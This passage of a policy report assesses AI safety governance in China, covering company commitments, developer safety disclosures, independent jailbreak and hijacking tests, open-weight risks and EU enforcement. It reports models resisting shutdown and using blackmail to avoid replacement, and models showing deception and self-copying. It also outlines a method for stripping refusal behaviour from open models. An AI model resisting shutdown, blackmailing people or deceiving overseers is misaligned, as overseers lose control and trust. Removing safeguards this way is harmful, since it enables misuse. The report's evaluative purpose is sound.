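Refused projects are also hard to find because committees need not publish their decisions. China's best-known case of a faked ethics review comes from biology. He Jiankui, the scientist who announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018, had forged his ethics approval. A court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. The punishment was severe, but it came under a different law and only after the experiment had become public.

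Enforcement against harmful content and misuse is much more visible. In June 2025 the CAC reported that a campaign against AI abuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 pieces of content. Its targets included tools for faking images of people without their consent. Chinese regulators can evidently act at scale when a rule is binding and violations are easy to see. However, these figures are not evidence about ethics reviews or human control.

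Binding rules do not guarantee compliance either. Since September 2025, AI services and online platforms have had to label AI-generated content. In January 2026 CAICT reported, without estimating the amount, that short-video platforms still carried a lot of unlabelled AI content, partly because detecting it was unreliable and expensive.

### What companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed AI Safety Commitments organised by an industry alliance. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found them very similar to the safety pledges that leading AI companies had made internationally. The Chinese commitments cover risk management, the security of models, data and infrastructure, transparency, and research on the safety of the most advanced AI.

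The commitments had 22 signatories by January 2026, according to CAICT, which drafted them. By July 2025, 18 companies had published a total of 43 examples of their practices, such as how they organise safety teams, attack their own models in tests and respond to emergencies. One example from each company for each of the six areas would have made 108, so the published examples cover at most 40% of a full account. Some companies may do more than they publish.

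The companies chose and described the 43 examples themselves, so the examples are evidence that documents exist and, at best, that procedures do. CAICT suggests that controlled tests and third parties could check such disclosures in future. The China Daily notes that the International AI Safety Report 2026 mentions the 17 companies' commitments. This is international recognition, but it does not show that the companies kept those commitments.

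CAICT is also not a neutral judge, because it drafts company commitments and runs safety tests, which gives it some interest in showing progress. *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, describes CAICT's central role in standards, safety evaluations and company commitments.

DeepSeek did not join a second, slightly expanded round of commitments in July 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Its absence does not prove that it had abandoned the first set.

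Some Chinese developers also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, either at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 or later. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework, set limits on severe risks, and not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks within those limits. AI Frontiers judged in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled these commitments, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy.

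The most detailed Chinese framework of this kind is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2025. AI Frontiers describes it as a detailed process for monitoring and managing risks. It calls for stronger safeguards and a more limited release when a model crosses a "yellow line", and for suspending development or release when it crosses a "red line". These thresholds give "controllable" a much more practical meaning than the 2021 Norms do, but other developers have no duty to adopt the framework.

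Less is known about how safety teams work inside companies. According to CAICT, Tencent and Alibaba have set up bodies to govern AI safety, and China Mobile has issued internal guidelines on AI risks. But in large companies the safety team usually belongs to one business unit, while the work also involves IT, research and legal staff. CAICT writes that a small department has difficulty getting a large group to act. For example, if the bank's AI safety team sat in its app division, it could struggle to delay a loan model that the lending division wanted to launch.

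Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around the World AI Conference, reports that China's leading laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. Several people argued that US limits on computing power leave the laboratories with less computing power for safety testing. This is plausible, but also a convenient argument against the limits. If the laboratories do generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, voluntary guidance will probably have much less effect than binding rules.

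### What developers publish about their models

The four developers below have all published something on safety, but much of it concerns harmful content:

- DeepSeek included a safety assessment in its paper on the R1 model in *Nature* (September 2025). It rated the model's own safety as moderate, similar to an earlier version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and rated it as much better with DeepSeek's external risk controls.
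- Alibaba released Qwen3Guard in September 2025, a set of separate models that classify requests and answers as safe, controversial or unsafe. One version can check an answer while the main model is still writing it.
- Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2 (July 2025) describes attacks designed to draw out harmful, private or insecure content, and compares the results with those of other open models.
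- Zhipu tested GLM-4.5 (2025) on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as bias, privacy and mental health. The model scored about 90%.

Some of these tests measure behaviour better than others. A model can pick the safe answer in a multiple-choice test and still act unsafely when it controls a computer. None of the four tests measures whether an agent will accept an interruption or a shutdown, which human control depends on. The tests also cover models from 2025, so they cannot show how newer ones such as Kimi K3 behave.

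The best-known shutdown experiments involve American models. CAICT cites one test in which OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, even when told to allow it, and another in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs to avoid being replaced. These results are public partly because American developers and outside researchers looked for such failures and published what they found. A Chinese model with no published shutdown test may be safer, equally unsafe or worse.

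### Independent tests

Outsiders have compared Chinese and Western developers in different ways. The network equipment company Cisco and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested models by attacking them. The Future of Life Institute, a US campaign group, graded companies. Shanghai AI Laboratory worked with Concordia AI to test models for dangerous abilities under the laboratory's own framework. Concordia AI also runs a separate monitoring platform, and its *AI Safety in China* announced the platform's report for the first quarter of 2026.

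| Assessment | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco, January 2025 | Whether attacks could make models answer 50 harmful prompts | Attacks succeeded every time on DeepSeek R1, 96% of the time on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 26% on OpenAI's o1-preview |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, July 2025 | Dangerous abilities and behaviour in seven areas, including cyberattacks, deception and self-copying | No model crossed a red line; some reasoning models crossed yellow lines on deception or self-copying |
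| CAISI, September 2025 | Resistance to a common jailbreak and to hijacking of agents | With the jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests, against 8% for US models; its agents were 12 times as likely to follow hijackers' instructions |
| Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Companies' safety policies, disclosures and practices | Anthropic and OpenAI C+; DeepSeek, Zhipu and the US company xAI D; Alibaba D− |
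| Concordia AI, first quarter of 2026 | Safety trends among leading models | Safeguards against misuse improved, while safety against loss of control stagnated |

Cisco's sample was small, but its result for R1 is still fairly strong. A model that refuses none of 50 prompts probably has a true refusal rate below about 6% (3/50) on similar prompts. Cisco's figure for Llama also shows that weak safeguards were not unique to Chinese models. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which has an interest in promoting American AI, so it would be useful for others to repeat its tests. Still, the gap it found is too wide to be explained by small differences in method.

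The Future of Life Institute's grades depend heavily on what companies publish. A company that tests its models thoroughly but keeps the results secret can get a bad grade, so a higher grade may reflect better disclosure. DeepSeek and Zhipu both rose from F to D between July and December 2025, but this does not show that their models had become easier to control.

Concordia AI's finding is more relevant to the phrase "controllable and trustworthy" because it separates misuse from loss of control. Developers seem to have made more progress in getting models to refuse harmful requests than in making them safe to work unsupervised. Concordia AI co-wrote the Shanghai framework and is close to part of the Chinese industry, but its conclusion is unflattering.

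Chinese institutions are also testing more models. Chen and Gu describe a 2026 evaluation by Dongbi Tech Data and Shanghai University of Finance and Economics that put 313 high-risk questions on science and technology to 38 Chinese and foreign models, but they give no scores. CAICT has invited companies to register for its 2026 safety evaluations, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Developers that expect a bad result can choose not to register, so the participants' average score may be better than the industry's.

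### Who controls an open model?

At least seven Chinese developers now release highly capable models with open weights, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report written from a US national security perspective. These developers cannot recall copies of their models, and they lose control of some safeguards. DeepSeek's own assessment found that much of R1's safety came from external risk controls. DeepSeek can run these controls on its own service but cannot force other operators to use them.

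Safeguards inside a model are easy to remove too. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models, including versions of Alibaba's Qwen. They averaged a model's internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction, r. They then removed that direction from the activity h at each step:

h′ = h − (h · r)r, where r has length 1.

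The altered models refused far fewer harmful requests but kept most of their other abilities. The method needs no retraining, so a person with modest skills can remove safeguards that took a developer months to build.

A developer therefore has to do most of its safety work before release. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data. Sheehan and Singer report that Framework 2.0 recommends this for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. There is some evidence that the protection lasts. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material related to biological weapons out of a model's training data. The model then withstood attempts to teach it the subject with up to 300 million words and word fragments of relevant text. However, it could still use such information when someone put it in the prompt. Framework 2.0 itself warns that terrorists could get dangerous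 knowledge from AI systems that retrieve documents.

The developer can also test a model on the assumption that someone will remove its safeguards, or offer it as an online service for some months before releasing the weights. If serious problems appear in those months, the developer can still withdraw the model.

A licence offers weaker control. DeepSeek's licence for its V3 model in December 2024 banned military use and fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights. A month later, DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence with no such limits. The V3 licence arguably barred a bank from letting the model refuse loans with no human involved. The MIT licence allows this, though China's privacy law still protects applicants in China. Even a strict licence is hard to enforce against an anonymous user in another country.

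The people who run a model can also lose control of it. CAICT gives the example of Ollama, a popular tool for running models such as DeepSeek's on one's own computers. Its default settings left a connection open without a password, and DeepSeek could not close it for users. Outsiders could therefore reach the model, extract sensitive information or disrupt the service.

Chinese guidance at first offered little on open-weight models. Sheehan and Singer call Framework 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of their risks. It warns that flaws in a base model can spread to the products built on it, and that criminals can more easily train "malicious models". Its only countermeasure is to better assess how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. CAICT acknowledges that simple developer-side safeguards do not work well for open models.

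Newer guidance puts more responsibility on whoever runs the software. After security problems with OpenClaw, an open-source program for AI agents, China's computer emergency response centre wrote separate advice for ordinary users, businesses, cloud companies and developers. TC260 drafted a guide covering use from installation to removal, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The industry alliance behind the 2024 commitments is concentrating on cloud companies, and 13 Chinese companies have signed separate commitments on the safety of agents.

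Cloud companies are a sensible place to intervene, because many people rent computing power to run a large model or agent. A cloud company can set safer defaults for thousands of customers and cut off an agent that is attacking other systems. It cannot control a model or agent running on someone's own hardware, and Chinese guidance has little influence over cloud companies abroad.

### The EU's enforcement record

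There is not much evidence yet about behaviour under the EU AI Act either. Its duties on human oversight have been postponed, so nobody can have broken them yet, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only four months ago. It is unclear whether any authority has fined a company under the Act itself.

In Europe, as in China, penalties have come from older laws. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million for breaking EU privacy rules. The case resembles that of the Beijing app fined by the internet authorities for excessive data collection. Both show that regulators will act against AI companies over personal data, but neither case was about whether people could control the AI.

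The EU also relies partly on promises. By August 2025 more than 20 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed the code of practice for general-purpose models. Meta refused, and no major Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Signing the code, like signing the Chinese pledges, is evidence of a commitment. But a binding law backs the EU code, and the Commission can now demand documents and test models.

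Better evidence should become available in the EU once the duties for high-risk AI systems begin. Providers will have to register most Annex III systems in a public database and report serious incidents to regulators. The database will mainly show that a company has filed the required information. Incident reports will give more direct evidence of behaviour, but regulators do not have to publish each one.
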